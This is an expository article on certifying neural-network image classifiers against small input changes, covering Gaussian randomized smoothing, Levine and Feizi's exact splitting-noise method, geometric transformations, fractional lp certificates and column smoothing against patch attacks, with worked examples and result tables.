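# Deterministic smoothing and geometric transformations in certifying the robustness of neural networks

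## Robustness certificates, smoothing and image transformations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class, such as "truck" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of trained parameters. They compute one score per class from the picture's pixel values and return the class with the highest score. These networks can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still misclassify slightly altered copies. An attacker can often find a change that is too faint for a person to notice but changes the predicted class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Pictures also change without an attacker when the camera tilts, shifts or moves closer.

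Research on certified robustness tries to prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same under a specified set of changes to its input. Deterministic smoothing, one way to get such a proof, averages the classifier's predictions over a fixed, finite set of altered inputs, which puts a provable limit on how fast the average can change as the input changes. Geometric transformations, such as rotations, translations and scalings, move image content rather than recolour it. They need some methods of their own because a small turn of the camera can alter almost every pixel.

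### Robustness at an input, and proofs of it

A classifier f is robust at an input x, up to size ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change one value from black to white, or to shift a hundred values by 0.1 each. For rotations, the set of changes is instead a range of angles, such as −10 to 10 degrees.

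A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction for one input stays the same under every change in a stated set. The certified radius is the largest size of change that the certificate covers. Researchers summarize a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate covering the stated changes.

A method is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case by a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete method may fail to certify a robust input, and its user cannot tell that case from a real weakness. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in their survey *SoK* that complete verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Most methods for larger networks therefore give up completeness and keep soundness.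 Some also relax soundness slightly, allowing a small probability, fixed in advance, of certifying a non-robust input.

Attacks give an upper bound on the number of images that a network classifies both correctly and robustly, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, an attack flips 20 of those answers, and a sound verifier certifies 60. The number is then between 60 and 75. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof would raise the lower one.

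### A stable answer can still be wrong

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the model is confidently wrong at x, it stays confidently wrong all around x. Proving correctness would require the true label at the moment of use. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a randomized classifier that ignores the picture and returns one fixed class three times out of four. Smoothing certifies this classifier at every input, but the certificates are worthless. They also note that a picture an attacker has already altered can carry a certificate for its wrong class.

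Certified accuracy partly fixes this, since it counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, but it still assumes that every image in the certified set deserves the same label as the image at its centre. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and altered digits within that limit until people read them as a different digit. The network agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but the limit was loose enough to let one digit become another, and in those cases keeping the original label was wrong.

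### The margin argument

Many certificates rest on one short piece of reasoning about how fast the class scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant c if its output changes by at most c for each unit of change in its input. Suppose that every class score has Lipschitz constant c, and that at input x the top score leads the runner-up by d. Move the input by a distance r. The top score falls by at most c·r and any rival rises by at most c·r, so the lead is still at least

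d − 2c·r.

This is positive as long as r < d/(2c), so the prediction cannot change within that distance. With scores of 0.8 and 0.3 and c = 0.25, the lead is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/(2 × 0.25) = 1. Levine and Feizi (2021) build their method on this form of the argument in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*.

An earlier version, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018), uses one constant L for the whole vector of scores, measured in ℓ2 distance, and obtains a radius of d/(√2·L). The factor is √2 instead of 2 because L limits the combined movement of all the scores, so the top score and its rival cannot both move by the full L·r.

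The argument requires a known Lipschitz constant, and for large networks this requirement tends to be where it fails in practice. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound with little computation, but the bound is usually far too pessimistic. For a network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. One remedy is to build and train the network so that its constant stays small. This restricts the network, and in the extreme case the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless. Smoothing instead leaves the network as it is.

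### Smoothing as averaging over altered inputs

A smoothed classifier makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each, and returns the class with the most votes or the highest average score. Two nearby inputs produce nearly the same collection of altered copies, so their vote shares must be nearly equal, even if small changes to an input sharply change the base classifier's output.

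A base score that jumps from 0 to 1 when a single brightness value passes 0.5 has no finite Lipschitz constant. Averaging this score over all brightness shifts between −0.2 and 0.2 gives a smoothed score that is 0 up to a brightness of 0.3, then rises linearly to 1 at 0.7. Its slope is at most 1/0.4 = 2.5. The same bound holds for any base score between 0 and 1, because it depends only on the width of the averaging window. The margin argument can therefore use this bound as its Lipschitz constant, without deriving one from the network's weights.

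The best-known form of smoothing uses Gaussian noise: an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the sharp guarantee for it. Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

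R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, with Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and with the share of votes for the winning class.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier consistent with the only known fact, that the top class wins with probability p under the noise around x. When the input shifts by δ, the consistent classifier that loses the most votes for that class has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its vote share for the class after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the smoothed answer cannot change within this distance for any base classifier consistent with p. No larger radius can be derived from p alone, because the worst-case classifier is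 itself a possible base classifier.

A fuller version of the result also uses the runner-up's probability q and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The margin argument leads to the same formula, because after Gaussian averaging the transformed scores Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹(q) each have Lipschitz constant 1/σ, and dividing their difference by 2/σ gives R. The fuller version helps when the vote is split. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.10, the simple formula certifies no radius, while the fuller one certifies a radius of 0.58σ.

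### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, because the noise can take infinitely many values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimate it by sampling, and their procedure became the standard one. It first runs the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, to guess the top class. It then runs the classifier on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for that class. The procedure uses this count to compute a lower confidence bound on p, and puts the bound into the formula instead of the raw share of votes. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

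The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution. It is the smallest value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would still have a probability above α. With the usual α = 0.001, the random draws for any one input lead to a false certificate with a probability of at most 0.1%, which allows up to ten false certificates on average over 10,000 inputs.

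Take σ = 0.5 and suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the top class. The raw share is 0.99, and it would give a radius of 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9890, with Φ⁻¹(0.9890) ≈ 2.290, so the procedure certifies 1.145. Sampling costs very little here. It costs much more when the vote is nearly unanimous, as the same calculation shows for other counts:

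| Votes for the top class | Lower bound on p | Radius in units of σ | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 of 100,000 | 0.595 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29 | 1.145 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35 | 2.17 |

If all n votes agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which is still below 1. With 100,000 votes, this caps the certified radius near 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that returns the same class on every input, whose true radius is infinite. Ten times as many votes raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

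Some methods use the samples more efficiently. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary, especially for shares close to 1, and gives a tighter bound that uses a random draw. He also gives procedures that check the votes as they arrive and stop early, since ten votes may be enough to show that an input has no chance of being certified at the desired radius. The two-class formula needs more care because it involves bounds on several vote shares at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, argue that a valid procedure must divide the permitted error α among all the classes, of which some datasets have a thousand. They group the unlikely classes together to make the division less wasteful.

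The method is attractive because it assumes nothing about the base classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of the images before any attack. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 12%, and the noise required had reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes sampling as the approach that scales to larger datasets and models than verification or exact certificates do.

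Deterministic smoothing replaces a method based on random sampling. Because the noise in that method can take infinitely many values, the method can only estimate the network's average output. Its certificates therefore hold only at a chosen confidence level, the radius it can certify is capped, and it needs 100,000 runs of the network. If the altered copies of an input come from a small finite set instead, one can run the network on all of them and compute the average exactly. Levine and Feizi did this for ℓ1 distance.

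### Rotation, translation and scaling

A geometric transformation leaves the scene alone and changes where each part of it lands. The transformation parameter, such as the angle of a rotation, fixes the result. To compute the new picture, software works backwards: for each pixel of the output it finds the place in the original from which the value should come. Working forwards would leave holes wherever no original pixel happened to land. With coordinates (x, y) measured from the centre of the image, the backward maps are the following, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, list them:

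| Transformation | Parameter | The output pixel at (x, y) takes its value from |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Translation | shift (v₁, v₂) | (x − v₁, y − v₂) |
| Scaling | factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shearing | slope m | (x − m·y, y) |

The source location usually falls between pixels, and interpolation fills the gap. The common choice is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer pixels count for more. If P(k, l) is the value of the original pixel at (k, l), the value at a location (u, v) is

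I(u, v) = Σ P(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|),

with the sum running over all pixels. Only those less than one step away in both directions have a weight above zero. A shift by whole pixels needs no averaging at all, while enlarging by a factor of 2 sends the output pixel (3, 1) to the location (1.5, 0.5), where four neighbours count a quarter each. Where the source lies well outside the original frame, every weight is zero and the output pixel is black, which is why a rotated image has dark corners.

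Now rotate an image by 10 degrees and follow the output pixel at (3, 1). With cos 10° = 0.985 and sin 10° = 0.174, its source is

(3 × 0.985 + 1 × 0.174, −3 × 0.174 + 1 × 0.985) ≈ (3.128, 0.464).

The four neighbours (3, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 1) have weights 0.467, 0.069, 0.404 and 0.059. If their brightness values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, are 200, 180, 60 and 40, as they might be at the edge of a bright object, the new value is about 132.5. The pixel at (3, 1) had the value 60 before the rotation, so its brightness has changed by more than a quarter of the full range.

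This explains why a certificate for small pixel changes gives little assurance against rotations. A change of 72.5 steps out of 255 is 0.284 on the scale from 0 to 1. Changing seventeen pixel values by this much gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.17, which exceeds the radius of 1.145 in the worked case above, and even a 32 by 32 image has more than a thousand pixel values. Because a single number, the angle, describes the entire rotation, the pictures that a rotation can produce form a thin curve through the space of all images. A ball wide enough to contain that curve would also contain a vast number of pictures that no rotation produces.

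A proof about rotations therefore has to follow the curve of rotated images. This is difficult because each pixel value is a nonlinear function of the angle, with a kink wherever the source location crosses a line of the pixel grid. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues treat the exact set of rotated images as too hard to compute and enclose it between linear bounds on every pixel. It is much easier to rotate the image to a thousand angles and run the classifier on each result, but even if no failure turns up, the angles in between remain unchecked.

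Work on pixel changes varies just as much in the guarantees it offers. Checking every copy in a finite set of altered images involves no chance, while sampling 100,000 noisy copies gives a result with a stated probability of error. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by passing the noise through a locally linearized version of the network, but the resulting radius depends on how closely that version matches the real network. All of these methods can report a radius or a percentage in the same format, so the figure alone does not show whether the guarantee is exact, statistical, conditional on an approximation, or absent.

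## Exact averaging for small changes in pixel values

Levine and Feizi's exact ℓ1 method, Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise, works with any base classifier, including a deep network. Earlier methods computed exact averages only for simple base classifiers such as nearest-neighbour and linear models, for attacks that overwrite part of the data, or for inputs with few dimensions.

Earlier ℓ1 methods added a random amount to every pixel value. Levine and Feizi coarsen the values instead, which lets them replace the random draws with a short fixed list of altered copies of the image.

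### Splitting a pixel's range

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a colour picture has three of them per pixel. For each value x_i the method takes a threshold s_i, uniformly distributed between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the amount of noise. A threshold below 1 splits the range into a lower part, from 0 to s_i, and an upper part, from s_i to 1. The altered copy gets the midpoint of the part that contains x_i. A threshold above 1 splits nothing, and the copy gets 0.5, the midpoint of the whole range. For λ of at least 0.5, the new value is

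x̃_i = (min(s_i, 1) + 1[x_i > s_i]) / 2,

where the last term is 1 if x_i lies above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Two nearby values, 0.6 and 0.7, show the effect:

| Threshold | New value for 0.6 | New value for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The copies differ only at the threshold of 0.65, which lies between the two original values. At every other threshold, the base classifier receives the same number for both, so its output is the same.

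A larger λ puts more thresholds above 1 and erases more of the picture. Half of the thresholds turn a value into mid-grey at λ = 1, and about 92% do at λ = 6.06, the highest setting in the experiments. For λ below 0.5, the method splits the range at s_i, s_i + 2λ, s_i + 4λ and so on, and the same guarantee holds.

### Why the average changes slowly

Let f be the base classifier's score for one class, with values between 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the average of f over the thresholds. Levine and Feizi prove that p has Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ) in ℓ1 distance. They do this by comparing two pictures x and x′ under the same thresholds.

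When a single pixel value changes by δ_i, from x_i to x′_i, the altered versions of the two values agree unless the threshold falls between x_i and x′_i. These values are |δ_i| apart, and the threshold is uniform over a length of 2λ, so the altered versions differ with probability |δ_i|/(2λ).

Now take the whole picture. The two altered copies differ if at least one pixel value differs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The copies therefore differ with probability at most

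|δ₁|/(2λ) + |δ₂|/(2λ) + … = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ),

where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 distance between the two pictures.

Where the copies are identical, the base scores are identical too and cancel in the difference of the averages. Where the copies differ, the scores can differ by at most 1, because both lie between 0 and 1. It follows that

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

With c = 1/(2λ), the margin argument's radius d/(2c) becomes λ·d, where d is the top class's lead over the runner-up. This lead is at most 1, reached when the vote is unanimous, so no certified radius can exceed λ.

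The constant 1/(2λ) is the smallest that works for every base classifier. Suppose λ is at least 0.5 and the base score is 1 when the first pixel's altered value exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If that pixel changes from black to white in the input, a distance of 1, the average score rises from 0 to 1/(2λ). The radius can still be smaller than necessary for a particular classifier, since it depends only on the lead and this worst-case slope.

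### From random thresholds to a fixed list

The proof uses only the distribution of each individual threshold, so the thresholds for different pixels don't have to be independent. Suppose λ = 1 and two pixel values each change by 0.1, so that each differs in the copies with probability 0.05. If the thresholds are independent, the probability that at least one value differs is 0.0975. If the pixels share one threshold, the probability is 0.05 when both values cross the same part of the range and 0.10 when they cross separate parts. The union bound is 0.10, which is at least as large as the probability in every case.

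The set of thresholds is finite because image files store each value as a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255, which gives q = 255 steps across the range. Levine and Feizi place the thresholds halfway between neighbouring levels, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, so a length of 2λ contains 2λq of them. They round λ down slightly to make this a whole number. A change of k grey levels crosses exactly k thresholds, so the probability in the first step of the proof stays the same.

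With independent thresholds, the network would still have to process all (2λq)^d combinations for d pixel values. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. At the highest noise level, the number of combinations has more than 10,000 digits.

A shared offset removes the exponent. Before training, Levine and Feizi draw one fixed number v_i for each pixel value and store the random seed that produced them. At test time a single base threshold runs through all 2λq positions, and each pixel value uses

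s_i = (s_base + v_i) mod 2λ.

The remainder operation wraps any threshold past 2λ back to the start of the range. Over the network's 2λq runs, each pixel value is therefore paired with every threshold exactly once, as the proof requires. The average of the outputs equals p(x) exactly.

The offsets vary between pixels because a single shared threshold, though simpler and still compatible with the proof, would make the classifier useless at high noise. With λ = 6.06 there are 3,091 thresholds, of which only 255 lie inside the pixel range. If all pixels shared a threshold, the other 2,836 would each produce a uniformly grey picture. The base classifier would assign the same class to all of those, and they would outvote the remaining 255, so every photograph would get the same class. With different offsets, each copy keeps some information about roughly 250 of the 3,072 values and shows mid-grey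 for the rest.

A network trained only on ordinary photographs would classify such copies poorly. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a useful certificate needs one trained on split pictures, with the same offsets in training and in use. Levine and Feizi repeated their standard-training experiments on CIFAR-10 with three seeds, and the best certified accuracies at each radius differed by less than 0.65 percentage points.

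The exact result requires pixel values to be restricted to stored grey levels. If an attacker could give the network unrounded numbers, an arbitrarily small change could move a value across a threshold. Levine and Feizi consider the restriction mild, because an altered picture must be a valid image file. A system that resizes pictures before smoothing would have to round the new pixel values to 256 levels, and the certificate would then cover changes to the resized picture instead of the original file.

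### Why added noise cannot share one draw

Uniform noise gives the same Lipschitz constant as splitting if every pixel value receives its own independent amount between −λ and λ. At λ = 0.5, the two kinds of noise are equivalent for a single pixel, up to a change of scale. However, averaging over the possible values of one random amount shared by all pixels does not guarantee the same constant, as Levine and Feizi show with a two-pixel counterexample.

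Adding the same random amount to both pixels of a two-pixel picture can make the average score change faster than the bound allows. For λ = 0.5, the bound limits the slope to 1. Suppose the base score is 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Adding the same amount to both pixels leaves their difference unchanged, so every copy of a picture gets the same score. That score is 1 for the picture (0.8, 0.2), where the difference is 0.6, and 0 for (0.6, 0.4), where the difference is 0.2. The average therefore drops from 1 to 0 over an ℓ1 distance of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is a slope of 2.5.

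With a shared threshold, the theorem's bound holds for the same two pictures. A threshold of 0.5, for example, turns both into (0.75, 0.25). Their copies differ only if the threshold falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, which has probability 0.4. The average output of any base classifier therefore differs by at most 0.4 between the two pictures.

Shared additive noise fails because it shifts the brightness of every pixel equally, leaving every contrast intact. The noise therefore doesn't affect a base classifier that responds to contrasts, and averaging doesn't make the classifier's output change more gradually with the pixel values. Splitting, however, destroys fine contrasts even when all pixels share one threshold.

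### A certificate at the highest noise level

Levine and Feizi label their noise levels by σ = λ/√3, the standard deviation of the corresponding uniform noise. At σ = 3.5, λ is 3.5 × √3 ≈ 6.062. The number of altered copies is 2 × 6.062 × 255, which rounds down to 3,091.

If the winning class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the lead is 0.5 and the certified radius is 6.06 × 0.5 = 3.03.

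The same result follows from counting votes. Changing one pixel value by one grey level moves it across one threshold, which affects exactly one of the 3,091 copies. At worst, that copy's vote switches from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two votes. A lead of 0.5 is about 1,546 votes, so closing it takes at least 773 single-level steps. Dividing 773 by 255 gives 3.03 again.

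The certificate holds however an attacker distributes these 773 grey levels. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, they change about every fourth value by one level, which nobody would notice. Concentrated on one pixel, they are enough to turn it from black to white, which takes 255 levels in each of three colours, or 765 in total.

### The size of a one-pixel shift

Moving the picture sideways by one pixel gives every position the value of its neighbour. Apart from the column that enters at the edge, the ℓ1 size of the shift is the sum of all differences between horizontal neighbours. Assume that neighbouring values differ by 5 grey levels on average, or 2% of the range, which describes a fairly smooth photograph. The shift then has an ℓ1 size of

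3,072 × 5/255 ≈ 60.

This is about twenty times the radius of 3.03 and ten times the largest radius that a unanimous vote could give at this noise level. The conclusion depends little on the assumed 5 levels. For the shift to fit within 3.03, neighbouring values could differ by only a quarter of a level on average, and a picture that smooth is nearly blank. Even moving a plain grey square of 8 by 8 pixels one pixel sideways, on an even background 100 levels lighter, changes the picture by 2 × 8 × 3 × 100 = 4,800 levels, an ℓ1 distance of 18.8.

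More noise would not solve the problem. Covering a distance of 60 with a lead of 0.5 requires λ = 120, and each altered copy would then keep information about roughly 13 of the 3,072 values. A classifier is unlikely to reach a lead of 0.5 with so little information. An ℓ1 certificate of this kind therefore does not cover even a one-pixel shift of an ordinary photograph.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

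Levine and Feizi compared their method with the best earlier one for ℓ1 distance, published by Yang and colleagues in 2020. Yang's method adds independent uniform noise and estimates the vote from 100,000 samples, with 99.9% confidence for each certificate. For a fair comparison, Levine and Feizi retrained all of Yang's models with the released code and used the same network designs and training schedules for their own. They tested 15 noise levels on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. They trained each model both on noisy copies alone and with "stability training", which also rewards a network for giving similar outputs on clean and noisy versions of a picture.

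The table gives the best certified accuracy of each method at each radius, over all noise levels and both kinds of training:

| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise, sampled | Splitting noise, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 72% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 47% | 51% |
| 3 | 39% | 43% |
| 4 | 27% | 36% |

Each entry comes from the best setting for its radius, so a column combines results from different classifiers. The splitting model that reaches 72% uses σ = 0.75, and the one that reaches 36% uses σ = 3.5. A user has to choose a noise level in advance and accept lower accuracy at the other radii.

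The advantage at radius 4 comes with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The model that certifies 36% of pictures classifies 55% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 57% for the best uniform-noise model. A splitting model without stability training does better than that uniform-noise model on both measures, with 34% certified and 65% correct. Without stability training, the best uniform-noise model certifies only 17%.

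Levine and Feizi tested 500 ImageNet pictures at three noise levels, and splitting noise gave higher certified accuracy at each level. With 500 pictures, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so small differences in accuracy mean little. At high noise, stability training tended to lower the splitting models' ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

Certification was also much faster with the exact method. At σ = 3.5 on CIFAR-10, it took 0.41 seconds per picture on one graphics card, compared with 13.44 seconds for the sampled method. This 33-fold speedup almost matches the reduction in network runs, from 100,000 to 3,091, so the saving comes from running the network less often. The exact method needs even fewer runs at lower noise (441 at σ = 0.5), while the sampled method always needs the same number. Procedures that stop sampling early, such as those Voráček proposed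 in 2024, could narrow the gap.

### Exactness and noise representation

The gain in certified accuracy could come from the new splitting noise, the exact computation of the average, or both. To separate these effects, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds, estimating the average by ordinary sampling instead of computing it exactly.

At the lowest noise level, σ = 0.15, all three methods performed about equally, though uniform noise was slightly ahead with stability training. At intermediate levels, the two sampled methods were nearly tied and the exact method beat both, so the gain came mainly from exactness. At high noise levels, the largest gap was between the two sampled methods, so most of the gain came from the type of noise. The nine-point advantage at radius 4 was for a model with σ = 3.5 and is probably due more to the type of noise than to exact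 averaging. Exactness contributed less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, particularly at high noise levels.

Exact averaging helps partly because it needs no safety margin for sampling error. It also gives the runner-up's true share of the votes, whereas the sampled procedure counts all votes not won by the top class as going to a single rival. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%, the exact method certifies a radius of 1.82 at λ = 6.06, and the sampled procedure certifies nothing. With shares of 60% and 20%, the exact method certifies 2.42 and the sampled procedure 1.21, before any allowance for sampling error. Some of this advantage comes from how the runner-up is treated rather than from exactness, since a sampled method could also bound the shares of several classes.

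The noise itself affects the two methods differently because they represent lost pixels differently. With uniform noise at λ = 6.06, any noisy value between −5.06 and 6.06 is equally likely for every original value, so it carries no information about the original. About 92% of noisy values fall in this range, and the network has to learn to ignore all of them. Splitting also erases 92% of the values, but it replaces each one with 0.5, so the network only has to learn to ignore that number.

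A simple formula converts one kind of noisy pixel into the other, so an additional network might be able to learn the conversion. Levine and Feizi tested this by placing a denoiser, a network trained to restore noisy images, in front of the classifier. They trained it in three ways, and the gap remained at high noise each time.

### Later ℓ1 certificates

Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, report significantly larger ℓ1 certificates for randomized smoothing without changing the classifier or the noise. Their formulae take into account that every value in an altered picture must stay between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9, for instance, can rise by at most 0.1, so the proof need not cover larger increases.

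More recent work on faster certification has moved away from exact averages. For example, the confidence bound in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* accounts for sampling error but not approximation error.

### Exact smoothing for other distances

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) extended exact smoothing to ℓp distances with p between 0 and 1. The ℓp distance raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and raises the sum to the power 1/p. With p = 1/2, turning k values from black to white gives a distance of k², while changing k values by one grey level gives k²/255. A radius of 40 therefore covers six complete changes or about a hundred single-level ones. Unlike ℓ1, such a distance allows much less total change when the change is spread over many values than when it is concentrated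 in a few.

The extension varies the spacing Λ between successive thresholds, which is always 2λ in the ℓ1 method. Two values that differ by z fall on different sides of a threshold with probability min(z/Λ, 1), which rises linearly with z until it reaches 1. If Λ varies from copy to copy and pixel to pixel, the probability becomes an average of these functions, a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. Levine and Feizi show how to choose the distribution of Λ so that the curve equals z^p/α, for any α of at least 1. The same union bound then limits the change in the average score to 1/α times the sum of all |δ_i|^p.

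Making this exact took an extra step because the spacings have unequal probabilities, so a shared offset cannot simply run through them. Using one common spacing for all pixels in a copy avoids the problem but gave poor results. Levine and Feizi instead solve an optimization problem to find a finite list of equally weighted spacings and thresholds whose curve comes close to the target without exceeding it. The base classifier loses a little information through this approximation, but the guarantee remains exact. The list has 1,000α entries, so the main experiments needed up to 18,000 runs of the network per picture.

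On CIFAR-10, with p = 1/2 and a radius of 40, the method certified 42% of pictures, compared with 29% when certificates were converted from the ℓ1 method. With p = 1/3 and a radius of 720, which corresponds to eight complete changes, the figures were 21% and 6%. On ImageNet, one model kept ordinary accuracy above 50% and certified many pictures to an ℓ1/2 radius close to 80. The practical value of these results is less clear because, as Levine and Feizi acknowledge, attacks limited by fractional distances have not yet appeared in practice. They also treat the limit p = 0, which counts how many values have changed. Their exact method here certifies somewhat less than a sampled one but is much faster.

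The technique does not extend beyond p = 1. Every curve it can produce is an average of lines that rise and then flatten, so it cannot start flat and grow steeper, as z² does. Bounding the sum of squared changes would require keeping the probability below z². For a change of one grey level, z² is 1/255², and a permitted curve that stays below this value there can reach at most 1/255 at z = 1. Black and white would then look different in at most one in 255 copies, which would give the base classifier almost no information about the image.

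An exact ℓ1 certificate implies an exact ℓ2 certificate, but only with a small radius. In stored pictures, an ℓ1 radius of 3.03 corresponds to a total change of 773 grey levels. The smallest ℓ2 change with that total alters 773 values by one level each, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is about √773/255 = 0.109. By comparison, Gaussian sampling certifies radii of 0.5 or more for many ImageNet photographs. In 2022 Levine and Feizi named exact ℓ2 certification at ImageNet scale as an open problem, and it appears to remain one.

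Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, compute exact ℓ2 certificates, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the input dimension. A Bernstein polynomial approximates a function by a weighted average of its values on a regular grid. With n + 1 grid points per dimension, d dimensions require (n + 1)^d evaluations. Even two points per dimension would require 2^3072 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image, a 925-digit number. Each weight is a product of one factor per dimension, as with independent noise, so the method cannot use a single offset shared by all dimensions.

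To make the method practical, Kao, Ko and Lu smooth only a small set of features deep inside the network. With five grid points per feature, six features need 15,625 evaluations. The layers that compute those features from the picture then need a Lipschitz bound from another source, which brings back the restriction on the network that smoothing was meant to avoid. Levine and Feizi report that Kao, Ko and Lu thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

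## Exact averaging over patches, decision stumps and quarter-turns

Splitting noise makes an exact average practical to compute because stored pixel values have only 256 levels. Exact averages are also practical in other problems. An attacker confined to one small square of a picture can alter only a few of its strips. Some simple models, such as decision stumps, treat each input feature separately, which makes their average under noise easy to compute. A square picture can be turned to four orientations without interpolation, so averaging over them takes four runs of the network.

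### Counting the columns that a patch can touch

In a patch attack, the attacker replaces one small square of the picture with arbitrary content, as a sticker on a stop sign does. Certificates for small pixel changes don't cover this. A 5 by 5 patch can turn 25 pixels from black to white, which changes 75 colour values by 1 each and gives an ℓ1 distance of 75. Splitting noise at its highest tested setting cannot certify more than 6.06.

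Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, give the base classifier one narrow column of the picture at a time. They replace everything outside the column with a code distinct from every real colour. In a picture w pixels wide, a column can start at any of w positions, wrapping around at the edge. The base classifier votes on each of the w columns, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

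Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and covers positions i to i + m − 1. A column of width s that starts at position a covers a to a + s − 1. The two overlap exactly when a lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, which leaves

(i + m − 1) − (i − s + 1) + 1 = m + s − 1

starting positions. For every other column, the base classifier receives the same pixels as before the attack, so its vote stays the same. The attacker therefore controls at most m + s − 1 votes. At worst, each of them moves from the winner to the runner-up and shortens the lead by two. A lead of more than 2(m + s − 1) votes is safe.

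For a CIFAR-10 image with w = 32, s = 4 and m = 5, a patch touches 8 of the 32 columns, so a lead of 17 votes is enough. Suppose "truck" has 20 votes, "car" has 3, and no other class has more than 3. The worst attack leaves "truck" with 12 votes and "car" with 11. A lead of exactly 16 can end in a tie. The smoothed classifier breaks ties in favour of the class listed first, so a lead of 16 is safe only if the winner comes earlier in the list.

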